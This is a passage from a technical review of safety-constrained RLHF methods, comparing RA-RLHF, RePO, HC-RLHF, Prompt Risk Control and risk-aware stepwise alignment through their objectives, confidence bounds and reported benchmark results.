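At a risk level of 0.2, if 8 of the 32 responses (25%) fall below the predicted threshold, the expression equals −0.25 and the threshold moves down. If only 4 fall below it, the expression is about +0.38 and the threshold moves up. The threshold settles where a fifth of the responses fall below it. Unlike the ranking in RA-RLHF, this defines a separate tail for each prompt.

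Liu and colleagues tested the model on film reviews, RealToxicityPrompts and prompts from the Safe RLHF project, using risk levels that were absent from training. They sampled 64 responses to each prompt and trained every method with five seeds. The table shows their Safe RLHF results for Pythia-70M, restated as costs, so lower is better. Each column shows the average cost over a given share of the worst responses to each prompt.

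| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 2.83 | 2.66 | 2.60 | 2.38 |
| Untuned, with the risk level described in the prompt | −0.98 | −1.17 | −1.46 | −1.63 |
| RA-RLHF trained at 0.9 | −5.57 | −6.62 | −7.55 | −8.74 |
| RA-RLHF trained at 0.1 | −8.48 | −8.68 | −9.06 | −9.14 |
| RA-RLHF trained separately at each tested level | −8.58 | −8.73 | −9.10 | −9.21 |
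| Adjustable model | −8.54 | −8.71 | −9.08 | −9.19 |

The adjustable model nearly matches the four separately trained ones, with differences of at most 0.04 and standard deviations between seeds of around 0.2. But RA-RLHF trained once, at a level of 0.1, is almost as good in every column, so there is little reason to adjust the level for these prompts. The trade-off is larger for film reviews, where the RA-RLHF model trained at 0.1 had an average positive-sentiment probability of 0.66 on the worst 20% of responses and 0.79 on the worst 80%, while the one trained at 0.9 had 0.29 and 0.89.

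The difference on the Safe RLHF prompts was somewhat larger when Gemma-4-31B, a language model, scored safety from 0 to 10. It rated the separately trained models safer than the adjustable one in 56.4% of comparisons at level 0.2 and about 53% at the other levels. This check matters because the training reward and the main test scores came from the same cost model.

Liu and colleagues also report results for Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but these should not count as independent confirmation until someone replicates them. The results for RA-RLHF on the Safe RLHF prompts cover five training levels and four test levels, giving 20 average scores per model. Pythia-2.8B's scores are all exactly 0.05 better than Pythia-70M's, and Llama's are all 0.11 or 0.12 better. With this much variation between seeds, separate training runs would normally produce differences that vary from one setting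 to the next.

### What testing several risk levels controls for

Liu and colleagues tested the risk setting by changing it while always measuring the worst 20% of responses. On the Safe RLHF prompts, the average cost of that group was −8.55 at a setting of 0.16, −7.12 at 0.34 and −6.12 at 0.46. Lower, stricter settings made the worst responses safer, apart from small reversals between neighbouring values. The rows of the table cannot show this effect because each row changes the share of responses being measured along with the setting. For any fixed set of responses, the worst 80% have an average cost no higher than the worst 20%, so the adjustable model's costs would fall from left to right even if the setting had no effect.

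This design removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between published models. The starting model, training data, reward model, number of updates and shared weights are the same at every setting, so none of them can explain the change in harm. A shared model might blur neighbouring risk levels together, but separately trained RA-RLHF models show a similar pattern. On the worst 20% of responses, training at risk levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 gave average costs of −8.48, −7.01 and −5.75.

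The design does not hold drift from the reference model constant, so stricter settings might change the model more. It also does not measure whether stricter settings make answers less useful. In one example, a user asks Pythia-2.8B how to make poison to kill their boss. At the stricter setting of 0.2, the model refuses and suggests talking to the boss or looking for another job. At 0.8, it also objects, but adds that any attempt to make a lethal poison should be supervised by a licensed professional. The looser setting makes the answer worse but no more useful, which is unsurprising because the reward includes a harm score but no helpfulness score.

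To compare risk-averse training with expected-cost training in this way, researchers would need to add a risk level of 1, where the tail average equals the ordinary average. They would also need a separate helpfulness reward and the same kind of cost limit at every level.

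## Rectified Policy Optimization (2024): counting violations prompt by prompt

Unlike RA-RLHF, rectified policy optimization (RePO) keeps Safe RLHF's two scoring networks and its limit of zero, but changes how the costs of different responses add up. It penalises a model for unsafe responses and gives it no credit for making safe responses safer.

Peng and colleagues posted the paper in October 2024 with results for Alpaca-7B alone, then added Meta's Llama 3.2-3B in a February 2025 revision. The figures below come from these two versions. A later version appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. In its abstract, Peng and colleagues add that average limits can leave some responses overly restrictive while others remain unsafe.

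### How safe responses offset unsafe ones

In the earlier example of safety compensation, a cost of −10 offsets a cost of +5 in the average. Training on the average can then go wrong in two ways. First, the objective weights every point of cost equally, so lowering −10 to −15 improves it as much as lowering +5 to 0, although only the second change removes a violation. Second, Safe RLHF reduces its multiplier λ whenever the average is under the limit, so training shifts towards helpfulness while half of the responses are still unsafe.

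The best evidence that this happens comes from training logs. Peng and colleagues chose three sets of training prompts: one on which Alpaca-7B's average cost started above the limit, one on which it started close to the limit, and one on which it started below. They then trained with both methods, using five seeds. They report that in the last steps of Safe RLHF, about a third of the responses in each batch of 128 were still unsafe, compared with a few under RePO. In the 2024 version, they also describe Safe RLHF training in which the number of unsafe responses rose.

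The paper's example of actual text is weaker evidence. Beaver-v1, the first Safe RLHF checkpoint, declined to give good reasons for killing a person. But when a prompt asked why someone should film a prank in which they swap a police officer's gun for a breadstick, it failed to point out the danger. This shows that the model's safety was uneven, but not that the good answer caused the bad one, because training with any objective can leave a model unsafe on some prompts.

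### The rectified penalty

RePO replaces each cost with its positive part, max(C, 0). A cost of +5 stays at 5, and a cost of −10 becomes 0. The objective is:

> maximise mean R(x, y) − λ · mean max(C(x, y), 0) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

For the two responses above, the mean positive part is 2.5, so the violation stays visible. Lowering −10 to −15 now gains nothing.

Peng and colleagues prove that this penalty can replace the strict limit. The positive part is never negative, so its mean is zero only if the model has no chance of giving an unsafe response. If λ can grow without bound, any model that still violates the limit gets an infinitely bad score, and the best of the other models solves the strict problem.

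Models A, B and C from the first section's table all had a mean cost of −2, but their mean positive parts are 0, 2.5 and 0.5. RePO's penalty is therefore five times as large for B, which has one violation of +25, as for C, which has five violations of +1. The penalty weights violations by size, despite RePO's emphasis on individual violations. It depends on the cost scale for the same reason CVaR does.

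The penalty is also closely related to CVaR. Setting the threshold s to zero in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives:

> CVaR(α) ≤ mean max(C, 0)/(1 − α)

For model B at level 0.9, the right side is 2.5/0.1 = 25, which equals its CVaR. For model C it is 5, well above its CVaR of 1. Reducing the mean positive part therefore lowers an upper bound on CVaR at every level, although the bound can be loose.

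Peng and colleagues describe their limit as applying to every prompt, but RePO computes a penalty for each sampled response and averages the penalties over all responses. For model C, the mean positive part is 0.5 whether half the prompts always fail or every prompt fails half the time. RePO stops safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones, but it doesn't give extra weight to a prompt that fails repeatedly.

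Unlike RePO, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) averages the costs before taking the positive part, so costs of −10 and +5 incur no penalty. The paper defends this choice by arguing that a limit on every response would lead to brittle optimisation of the worst violation. That objection applies more to the strict limit than to RePO's penalty, which averages the violations rather than targeting the largest one.

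### Why the penalty weight never falls

After each batch, RePO updates its weight by this rule:

> new λ = the smaller of: old λ + α · mean max(C, 0), and λ_max

If the positive parts average 2.5 and the step size α is 0.1, λ rises by 0.25. If they average 0.1, it rises by 0.01. If the batch has no violations, λ doesn't change. Safe RLHF can lower its multiplier because an average cost can be below the limit. A mean positive part can't be below zero, so λ never falls and accumulates past violations.

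Without a cap, the weight λ could keep growing until the model became too cautious to be useful. Peng and colleagues therefore let it range from 1 to 15 for Alpaca-7B and from 1 to 80 for Llama. Once λ reaches its cap, RePO maximises the reward minus a fixed multiple of the violations, and the proof of equivalence to the strict limit no longer applies.

The practical algorithm makes another change. PPO doesn't train directly on costs. It uses advantages, which measure how much better or worse an outcome is than expected, and the sign of an advantage does not show whether a response is safe. RePO therefore splits each batch by whether the cost is above zero and uses a different objective for each part. With λ = 4, the weights are:

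| | Reward weight, safe response | Cost weight, safe response | Reward weight, unsafe response | Cost weight, unsafe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| RePO | 1 | 0 | 1/5 | 4/5 |

RePO thus removes the cost from safe responses and multiplies the weight on their helpfulness by five. At λ = 15, the factor would be 16. This could help explain why a method with a stricter safety objective also scores well on helpfulness.

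It also relies heavily on the cost model's zero point. A response with a cost of −0.1 receives no safety penalty, even though that score corresponds to a predicted chance of about 48% that an annotator would call the response unsafe.

### Results with the cost model

The first evaluation used the test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the Safe RLHF project's public dataset, and the same reward and cost models used to train RePO. The baselines included Safe RLHF, represented by Beaver-v1, and SACPO, the method from *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024). SACPO uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. SACPO trains first for helpfulness and then for safety, and it formally requires a minimum level of average safety.

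| Model based on Alpaca-7B | Change in reward | Cost | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | – | 6.24 | 43.99% |
| Safe RLHF (Beaver-v1) | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% |
| SACPO | −0.04 | −6.93 | 75.85% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% |

The 2024 caption describes the cost column as the change from Alpaca-7B, but Alpaca-7B's own entry is 6.24 rather than zero, so the entries may be plain averages. If they are changes, the averages are −6.26 for Safe RLHF, −0.69 for SACPO and −7.61 for RePO. Either way, all three trained models meet an average limit of zero, and RePO's average is 1.35 below Safe RLHF's.

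RePO's violation rate is 3.92%, compared with 9.42% for Safe RLHF, and its reward is 1.72 higher. This improvement on both measures is the strongest result in RePO's favour. Putting more weight on safety usually reduces helpfulness somewhat, so it is hard to explain the improvement as the effect of training Safe RLHF with a heavier penalty.

Another scorer still needs to confirm the helpfulness gain. One sample shows what the scores may miss. When asked for a baseball player's home address, Beaver-v1 declined in one sentence. RePO's version of Alpaca-7B declined in a long paragraph that misstated the law, suggested following the player on social media, gave advice about public records and ended with a disclaimer about machine-generated text. A reader could easily prefer the shorter refusal.

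### Results with GPT-4

For the second evaluation, GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 10 for safety, and a score above 5 counted as safe. Only 100 of the prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF. The others came from four sets used by Bianchi and colleagues: PhysicalSafety (bad advice about everyday dangers), CoNa (requests for hateful speech), Controversial (contentious topics), and MaliciousInstructions. PhysicalSafety includes, for example, a request for a reason to hold soda in your mouth for an hour to remove plaque.

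The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4o classified as safe. The number of prompts in each set is in brackets, and the last column is the average across sets, weighted by size.

| Model | PKU-SafeRLHF (100) | PhysicalSafety (100) | CoNa (178) | Controversial (40) | MaliciousInstructions (100) | All, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 48.0 | 16.0 | 19.8 | 20.0 | 15.5 | 24 |
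| with Safe RLHF | 81.0 | 22.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 66.3 | 51 |
| with SACPO | 69.0 | 33.0 | 63.5 | 80.5 | 61.2 | 60 |
| with RePO | 94.0 | 49.0 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 84.7 | 72 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 37.0 | 16.0 | 20.2 | 22.5 | 15.6 | 22 |
| with Safe RLHF | 73.0 | 24.0 | 42.6 | 42.5 | 50.0 | 46 |
| with SACPO | 35.0 | 11.0 | 25.9 | 47.4 | 18.6 | 25 |
| with RePO | 86.0 | 49.0 | 68.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 69 |

On Alpaca-7B, GPT-4o's overall rates are about 51% for Safe RLHF and 72% for RePO, far below the cost model's 90.58% and 96.08%. The difference in judges doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, because GPT-4o's rates on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts alone are 81% and 94%. For Safe RLHF, about 10 points of the gap appear on prompts from this same dataset, and the other 30 appear only after adding the four other sets. For RePO, the split is about 2 points and 22. Even the gap on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts is uncertain,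 because a sample of 100 prompts can easily be off by several points. Separating judge error from real differences requires human labels on the same responses.

The ranking of the two baselines, Safe RLHF and SACPO, also depends on the choice of prompts. On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF does much better than SACPO when scored by the cost model, but worse by GPT-4o's overall rates. In the 2024 version, Peng and colleagues suggest that SACPO may be less prone to overfitting the errors of reward and cost models. But on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, Safe RLHF also leads by GPT-4o's rates, 81% to 69%. The reversal comes from the other prompts, so poor transfer from the training prompts explains it at least as well.

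RePO outperformed Safe RLHF on all five sets with both starting models. This is useful evidence, but RePO still fails often for a method meant to make every response safe. More than half of its answers to the PhysicalSafety prompts were unsafe with either model, and SACPO did better than RePO on the Controversial prompts with Alpaca-7B.

GPT-4o also compared responses in pairs. On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with Alpaca-7B, RePO won 63% of its comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 18%. With Llama, each method won 42%. The remaining comparisons were draws. These results don't measure helpfulness separately, because GPT-4o was told to give one overall score for harmlessness, helpfulness and detail, with priority for harmlessness.

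### Whether the comparison isolates the penalty

Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as an ablation study, an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect. The comparison can't isolate that effect on Alpaca-7B, because the Safe RLHF model is Beaver-v1, which they downloaded rather than trained.

The Llama comparison is better controlled because the researchers trained both methods. Both runs started from the same model, which they had first trained on the Alpaca instructions, and used the same reward and cost models, drift penalty, limit, range for λ and step size for λ. But the language model's learning rate was 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ for RePO and 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ for Safe RLHF, so RePO took steps 2.5 times as large in a single pass through the data. The listed settings also include a reward scale of 0.05 for RePO and none for Safe RLHF. Different methods can need different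 learning rates, but a fair test would search the same range for each.

Even with identical settings, RePO would differ from Safe RLHF in three ways: it ignores negative costs, its λ never falls, and it gives safe responses their full reward weight. Testing these differences separately would require intermediate versions. One could use ordinary costs with a λ that never falls, another could use only the positive parts of costs with a fixed λ, and a third could keep RePO's penalty but give all responses the same reward weight.

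RePO's lower average cost could also explain its lower violation rate. If 5.5% of Beaver-v1's responses had costs between 0 and 1.35, lowering every cost by 1.35 would be enough to match RePO's violation rate, with no change in the shape of the distribution. To show that the rectified penalty prevents compensation, researchers would have to compare models with the same average cost and check whether RePO's had fewer violations. They could get such models by training with Safe RLHF at several cost limits. Dai and colleagues used a limit of −3 in their later rounds, which would have kept up the pressure to reduce costs in some runs where a limit of zero let that pressure drop.

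SACPO on Llama is a poor test of average limits. GPT-4o judged 35% of the trained model's responses to the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts safe, compared with 37% before training. Safety compensation occurs only when an acceptable average hides bad responses. Training made this model no safer on these prompts, so it may not have met even an average limit. The training recipe is more likely the problem. Peng and colleagues reused settings from the original SACPO work, including a fixed safety weight equivalent to λ = 4, which could not rise when the model remained unsafe.

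These problems do not invalidate the broader result that RePO produced safer responses than Safe RLHF on both starting models, with a higher reward on Alpaca-7B. The experiments are stronger evidence that RePO works as a training recipe than that the rectified penalty is the reason it works.

### Other limits on individual responses

*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) has a cleaner design. It puts four versions of a training problem in one framework: a fixed penalty, a limit on the average, a limit on every training example, and a limit on every example that can be relaxed in exchange for a penalty. The average version has a single multiplier, while the two per-example versions have one for each example. A prompt that keeps failing can therefore gain weight without raising the weight on all the others, which is not possible with RePO's single λ.

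Hounie and colleagues set safety limits on the probability of a refusal, which must be high enough for every unsafe prompt and low enough for every safe one, so over-refusal also counts as a violation. The penalty for relaxing a limit grows with the square of the relaxation, so relaxing it by 4 is penalized 16 times as much as relaxing it by 1. They report that limits on individual examples reduced the largest violations while largely preserving performance. Because their limits apply to particular refusals and not to the costs of freely sampled answers, this finding supports the general idea of prompt-by-prompt limits more than it confirms RePO's results.

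A strict limit can also apply while a model is writing, with no change to its weights. InferenceGuard, the method that Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, introduced, gives each response a safety budget d and requires:

> the sum over tokens of γᵗ · (safety cost at token t) ≤ d, with probability 1

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later costs. The expected-cost version would require only that the average of this sum be at most d. InferenceGuard tracks the remaining budget as it generates several possible continuations, and heavily penalises those that use it up. The theory assumes that no token has a negative cost, so harmless text later in a response cannot offset harmful text earlier, much as safe responses cannot offset unsafe ones in RePO.

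The guarantee applies to an ideal solution of the problem, but the working system searches a limited number of continuations. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, Ji and colleagues measured safe-response rates of 91.04% with Alpaca-7B and 100% with Beaver-v3. They counted a response as safe if its total cost stayed within a budget of 10, so the 91.04% is not comparable with RePO's 96.08%, which is based on a threshold of zero.

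## High-confidence Safe RLHF (2025): testing a model before accepting it

Safe RLHF and RePO both push a model towards a limit on cost, but neither checks that the finished model meets it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) added this check in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, keeps Safe RLHF's limit on the mean cost. It trains the model against a stricter version of that limit, then tests the result on prompts held back from training. If the model fails, HC-RLHF returns no model.

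### The acceptance test

The finished model answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the algorithm computes an upper confidence bound on the mean cost:

> U = mean cost + t · s/√m

Here m is the number of answers and s is the standard deviation of their costs. The factor t comes from Student's t distribution and depends on δ, the failure probability that the developer will accept. HC-RLHF returns the model if U is at or below the limit τ, and otherwise reports "No Solution Found". The developer might then go back to the base model. With 4,000 answers, δ = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 10, t is about 1.28 and the margin is 0.20, so a limit of 0 requires a measured mean of −0.20 or lower. (The printed algorithm compares the bound on the raw costs with zero, which is correct only when τ is zero. For any other limit, it has to subtract τ first.)

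The whole procedure is guaranteed to return a model whose true mean cost exceeds τ with probability at most δ. A run that ends in "No Solution Found" counts as safe, so the guarantee doesn't give the probability that an accepted model is safe. Suppose a training recipe always produces models slightly over the limit. With δ = 0.1, almost 10% of runs could still pass, and every accepted model would be unsafe. The guarantee would still hold because the other runs would return no model.

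The bound also assumes, among other things, that the costs are independent draws from the same distribution. If an evaluator samples ten answers to each of 100 prompts, and the ten costs for each prompt are nearly identical, the test has about 100 independent observations instead of 1,000, and its margin should be about three times as wide.

The sample mean must also be approximately normal. That is reasonable for thousands of cost-model scores, but not for harm that is both rare and enormous. Suppose costs measured real damage, and one response in 2,000 had a cost of 3,000 while all others had a cost of −1. The true mean would be about +0.5, but 61% of samples of 1,000 would contain no disaster at all, and the model would pass. Chittepu and colleagues give an alternative based on Hoeffding's inequality, which needs no normality but requires every cost to lie between known limits a and b:

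> U = mean cost + (b − a) · √(ln(1/δ)/(2m))

For 1,000 costs between −30 and 30, the margin at 95% confidence is 2.3. If the costs had a standard deviation of 10, the t-test's margin would be 0.52.

A more basic problem is that the limit of zero has no fixed relation to what people would call unsafe, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, avoid relying on such a scale. They sample several answers to each prompt, discard those with a machine score above a cut-off, and use human ratings to choose a cut-off that keeps the risk below the limit. Their guarantee holds even if the machine scores are badly wrong, though the system may then have to decline more prompts.

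### The pessimistic training limit

During training, HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the mean with:

> mean cost + K · (standard deviation of the costs) ≤ τ
>
> K = 4 · t₁/√B + 2 · t₂/√n

B is the batch size, n is the number of held-out prompts, and t₁ and t₂ are the corresponding values from Student's t distribution. Training repeatedly checks a changing model against the same data, which can make the model look safer than it is. Chittepu and colleagues chose the multipliers 4 and 2 by experiment to compensate for this.

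High-confidence Safe RLHF generated 32 responses at a time on each of four processors and held back 4,000 prompts. If B is 128, training adds K ≈ 0.50 standard deviations to the mean, while the acceptance test adds only about 0.02. With a standard deviation of 10, training therefore aims for a mean of −5.0 or lower, although −0.20 is enough to pass.

Unlike Safe RLHF's training limit, this one depends on how the costs are spread. Models A, B and C from the first section all have a mean cost of −2, but their standard deviations are 0, 9 and 3. With K = 0.5, they score −2, +2.5 and −0.5, so only B exceeds a limit of zero. At this K, lowering a cost one standard deviation above the mean reduces the penalty three times as fast as lowering one that is one standard deviation below. HC-RLHF is therefore mildly risk-averse in training, even though its guarantee covers only the mean.

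The standard deviation is still a poor substitute for a tail measure. A model with nine costs of +1 and one of −29 has the same mean and standard deviation as B, so it gets the same score, although its worst response is only slightly over the limit. K also shrinks as the batch grows, so changing hardware settings can loosen the limit.

### The experiments

Chittepu and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama 3.2-3B on the Alpaca instructions, then with either HC-RLHF or Safe RLHF. Both methods used the same reward model and cost model, which avoids one of the main problems with downloaded baselines.

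Two experiments tested how often the methods return an unsafe model, meaning one whose mean cost on a large separate dataset is above the limit:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2-1.5B | Llama 3.2-3B |
| Training set | 1,000, resampled for each run | 72,000 |
| Limit on the mean cost | 0 | 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12 |
| Runs | 30 | 1 per method at each limit |
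| Unsafe models from HC-RLHF | 0 of 30 | 0 of 5 |
| Unsafe models from Safe RLHF | Not tested | 2 of 5, at −9 and −12 |

The first experiment is consistent with the promised failure rate of at most 10%, but only barely supports it. A procedure that failed exactly 10% of the time would have no failures in 30 independent runs about 4% of the time. All 30 candidates also passed the acceptance test, so training without the test would have given the same result.

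The second experiment is too small to estimate a failure rate for either method, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. Safe RLHF is also trained to meet the limit exactly, so a small error can leave its mean above the limit, whereas HC-RLHF is trained to stay well below it. The results don't show how far the failing models missed the limit. Safe RLHF might also have passed at −9 if it had been trained with a lower limit. A developer could apply the same acceptance test to Safe RLHF, because the test works on a model from any training method.

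The cost model classified 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's individual answers as safe, depending on the starting model and on whether HC-RLHF's answer had the higher or lower reward. The trained models did much better than the test required. But the same cost model had guided their training, and its zero point is arbitrary.

When both methods gave safe answers, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's as more helpful in 70.21% of cases for Llama and 92.2% for Qwen2.5-3B. A language model also judged pairs of answers, in random order. The main text calls this judge GPT-4, but the appendix identifies it as gpt-4o-mini, a smaller model.

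| Judgement | Starting model | HC-RLHF wins | Ties | Safe RLHF wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 100 prompts | Llama 3.2-3B | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Helpfulness, 100 prompts | Qwen2.5-3B | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Harmlessness, 100 prompts | Llama 3.2-3B | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Harmlessness, 100 prompts | Qwen2.5-3B | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| Overall, safety prompts by category | Llama 3.2-3B | 28% | 55% | 17% |
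| Overall, safety prompts by category | Qwen2.5-3B | 35% | 45% | 20% |

The helpfulness leads are too large to be explained by the choice of 100 prompts. The harmlessness leads are borderline, which is odd for a method designed for safety. A stricter limit on cost should not by itself make answers more helpful, so another difference may explain the helpfulness leads. HC-RLHF used a version of REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO, and compared two responses to each prompt. The rest of the set-up followed the Safe RLHF code, so the baseline may well have used PPO. These comparisons also don't measure how much either method varies between training seeds.

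### A safe average with many unsafe responses

A model can pass a high-confidence test of its mean cost even if many of its responses are violations. Suppose a model has a mean cost of −1 and a standard deviation of 10 on 1,000 held-out prompts. The 95% upper bound on its mean cost is −1 + 1.65 · 10/√1,000, or about −0.48, so the model passes a limit of zero. If its costs are normally distributed, about 46% of its responses have a cost above zero and are therefore violations.

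Testing on more prompts makes the test easier to pass without making any response safer. With 100,000 prompts, the margin shrinks to 0.05, so the same model would pass even with a mean of −0.1. The training limit helps only partly, because a model that exactly meets it, with a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 10, would still have a violation rate of 31% under the same assumption of normality.

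The fault lies in the choice of quantity, because the same 1,000 costs are enough to reject the model on other measures:

| Measure | Estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | −1 | −0.48 |
| Violation rate | 46% | 49% |
| CVaR at 0.9 | 16.5 | 17.6 |

A developer can bound the violation rate by scoring each violation as 1 and every other response as 0, then applying the t-test to those scores. The CVaR bound uses a formula from Chen and colleagues, which raises every cost below VaR to VaR, takes the standard deviation of the resulting list and divides it by 1 − α. At α = 0.9, this multiplies the standard deviation by ten, because only a tenth of the sample is in the tail. Like the t-test, the formula relies on a normal approximation that improves as the sample grows.

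### Prompt Risk Control

Developers can also apply acceptance tests to the system prompt, the instruction they place before every user's message. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) starts with a list of candidate system prompts and runs the model with each one on a validation set. It then calculates an upper bound on a chosen measure of harm for each one and keeps those whose bound is below the limit. The measure can be the mean, VaR, CVaR or a measure of inequality between users, such as the Gini coefficient.

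For tail measures, the method first finds a bound on every quantile at once. One simple version relies on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed share of responses below any threshold differs from the true share by less than:

> ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.043. The true 0.9 quantile is then no higher than the observed 0.943 quantile. Averaging these raised quantiles over the tail gives a bound on CVaR. The sample provides no upper limit for the top 4.3% of cases, so the calculation must use the worst possible score for them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the bound on CVaR at 0.9 would be 0.43 even if all 1,000 observed scores were zero. Guarantees about a tail therefore need a scale with a maximum, and much more data than guarantees about a mean. More refined methods, such as the Berk–Jones bound that Zollo and colleagues used in their chatbot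 experiment, reduce the margin.

That experiment tested 20 system prompts with Flan-T5-XXL, an 11.3-billion-parameter model, on 3,500 user messages. To pass, a system prompt had to keep the toxicity score at or below 0.05 for at least 92.5% of responses, with 95% confidence. The system prompt with the highest average helpfulness reward broke this limit on a separate test set, where its response at the 0.925 quantile of toxicity recommended a bomb to someone who wanted to sabotage a roller coaster. The most helpful system prompt that passed stayed within the limit, and with it the model refused the same request. The two system prompts seemed almost interchangeable, with one telling the chatbot to share wisdom and be friendly and the other telling it to spread positivity and be kind.

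This shows that a model with the best average can still give unacceptable responses. But the limit on VaR did not restrict how toxic the remaining 7.5% of responses could be.

### When the prompts change

Both guarantees apply to the mix of prompts the test set was drawn from. Suppose a model's mean cost is −2 on ordinary prompts and +5 on hostile ones. If 10% of the test prompts are hostile, the overall mean is −1.3, and the model passes if the sample is large enough. If attackers later raise the hostile share to 30%, the mean rises to +0.1 and the same model no longer meets the limit. Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may rephrase requests to evade detection, and that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common.

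Zollo and colleagues measured a small case of this. They used ordinary messages to calculate an upper bound on a chatbot's median toxicity, then tested it on prompts that people had written to provoke harmful output. The bound was 0.00078, but the median on those prompts was 0.00083, so the bound narrowly failed.

They also developed a correction for when the developer has a sample of the new prompts but no scores for them. A classifier estimates how much more common each scored prompt is in the new mix than in the old one. The method keeps each scored prompt with probability proportional to that ratio, so that the remaining set resembles the new mix, and then widens the bound to allow for errors in the estimated ratios. The corrected bound was 0.01541, which held but was almost 19 times the actual median. The correction can also discard most of the data, keeping about 2,000 of 40,000 scored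 prompts if one kind of prompt becomes 20 times as common.

This approach cannot cover an unforeseen attack, because no scored prompt resembles it. It also assumes that the same prompt still produces the same distribution of harm, which stops being true if the developer changes the model or its sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random its answers are). Other guarantees have a similar restriction. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) controls CVaR directly, but only when the calibration cases and later cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

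### When developers reuse the test set

If HC-RLHF reports "No Solution Found", a developer may well adjust the training settings and try again on the same held-out prompts. If ten candidates each have a true mean just above the limit and a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 65% when their results are independent. Sharing a test set usually makes the results more alike and lowers that figure, but the promised 10% bound on the chance of accepting an unsafe model no longer holds.

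Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformal Policy Control* that this happens because picking the most heavily optimised candidate that still looks safe favours candidates whose risk was underestimated by chance. Their method mixes a known safe model with an optimised one, gradually shifting the mixture from the first towards the second. It accepts a mixture only if that mixture and all the safer ones it evaluated meet the risk limit after a conservative adjustment.

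A simpler remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide δ by the number of planned tests. For ten tests, each would use δ = 0.01 instead of 0.1. With 4,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 10, this increases the margin only from 0.20 to 0.37. Zollo and colleagues recommend the same correction when a developer tests several system prompts or measures of harm. Their guarantee covers all the accepted system prompts together, so the developer can choose the most helpful of them using the same data.

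The correction does not work if developers read the failed answers and train the next candidate to fix them, because that candidate's score on those prompts then partly reflects its training. A valid bound then requires new prompts.

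## Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment (2025): comparing curves of helpfulness and harmlessness

An acceptance test shows whether a model meets a safety limit, but not how much helpfulness the developer gave up to meet it. Zhang and colleagues measured helpfulness and harmlessness for their method, risk-aware stepwise alignment (RSA), at ten settings. They did the same for SACPO, the expected-cost method they built RSA on.

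### Helpfulness first, then safety

In theory, SACPO loses nothing by training for helpfulness first and safety second. With a fixed weight λ on cost, the best model under the drift penalty gives each response a probability proportional to:

> π₀(y | x) · exp((R(x, y) − λ · C(x, y))/β) = [π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)] · exp(−λ · C(x, y)/β)

Apart from a constant for each prompt, the part in square brackets is the best model for helpfulness alone, so safety training can start from that model, with β/λ as its drift penalty. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* notes that the order of the steps should not matter, but the two orders sometimes gave noticeably different results in its experiments.

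RSA keeps both steps and adds a nested risk measure. This measure works backwards from the end of the response and, at every token, gives extra weight to the worse continuations. A static measure, such as the CVaR in earlier sections, applies only once, to the costs of finished responses.

Static and nested CVaR can differ for the same distribution of costs. Suppose a quarter of a model's responses cost 8 and the rest cost 0, so the static CVaR at 0.5 is 4. If one token settles the outcome, the nested CVaR is also 4. But if a response costs 8 only when two tokens in a row go wrong, each with probability one-half, the nested CVaR is 8. After a bad first token, the worst half of the continuations costs 8, and that bad token makes up the worst half of the first tokens. *RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024) explains that algorithms can compute nested measures one step at a time,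 but the results are hard to interpret. For example, a nested CVaR at 0.9 is not the average cost of the worst 10% of responses.

### A risk measure on drift

No cost scores enter RSA's training loss. The safety step takes SACPO's DPO loss and adds a term that sums the following quantity over the tokens of a response:

> Φ of log(π_h(z | s)/π(z | s)), taken over the possible next tokens z

Here π_h is the helpfulness-trained model, π is the model in training, s is the prompt plus the text so far, and Φ is the risk measure. Each log-ratio measures how far training has moved the probability of one token, so Φ describes the tail of the model's drift. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already used this term in Ra-DPO, a single-objective method, and presented it as a way to suppress drift from the reference model.

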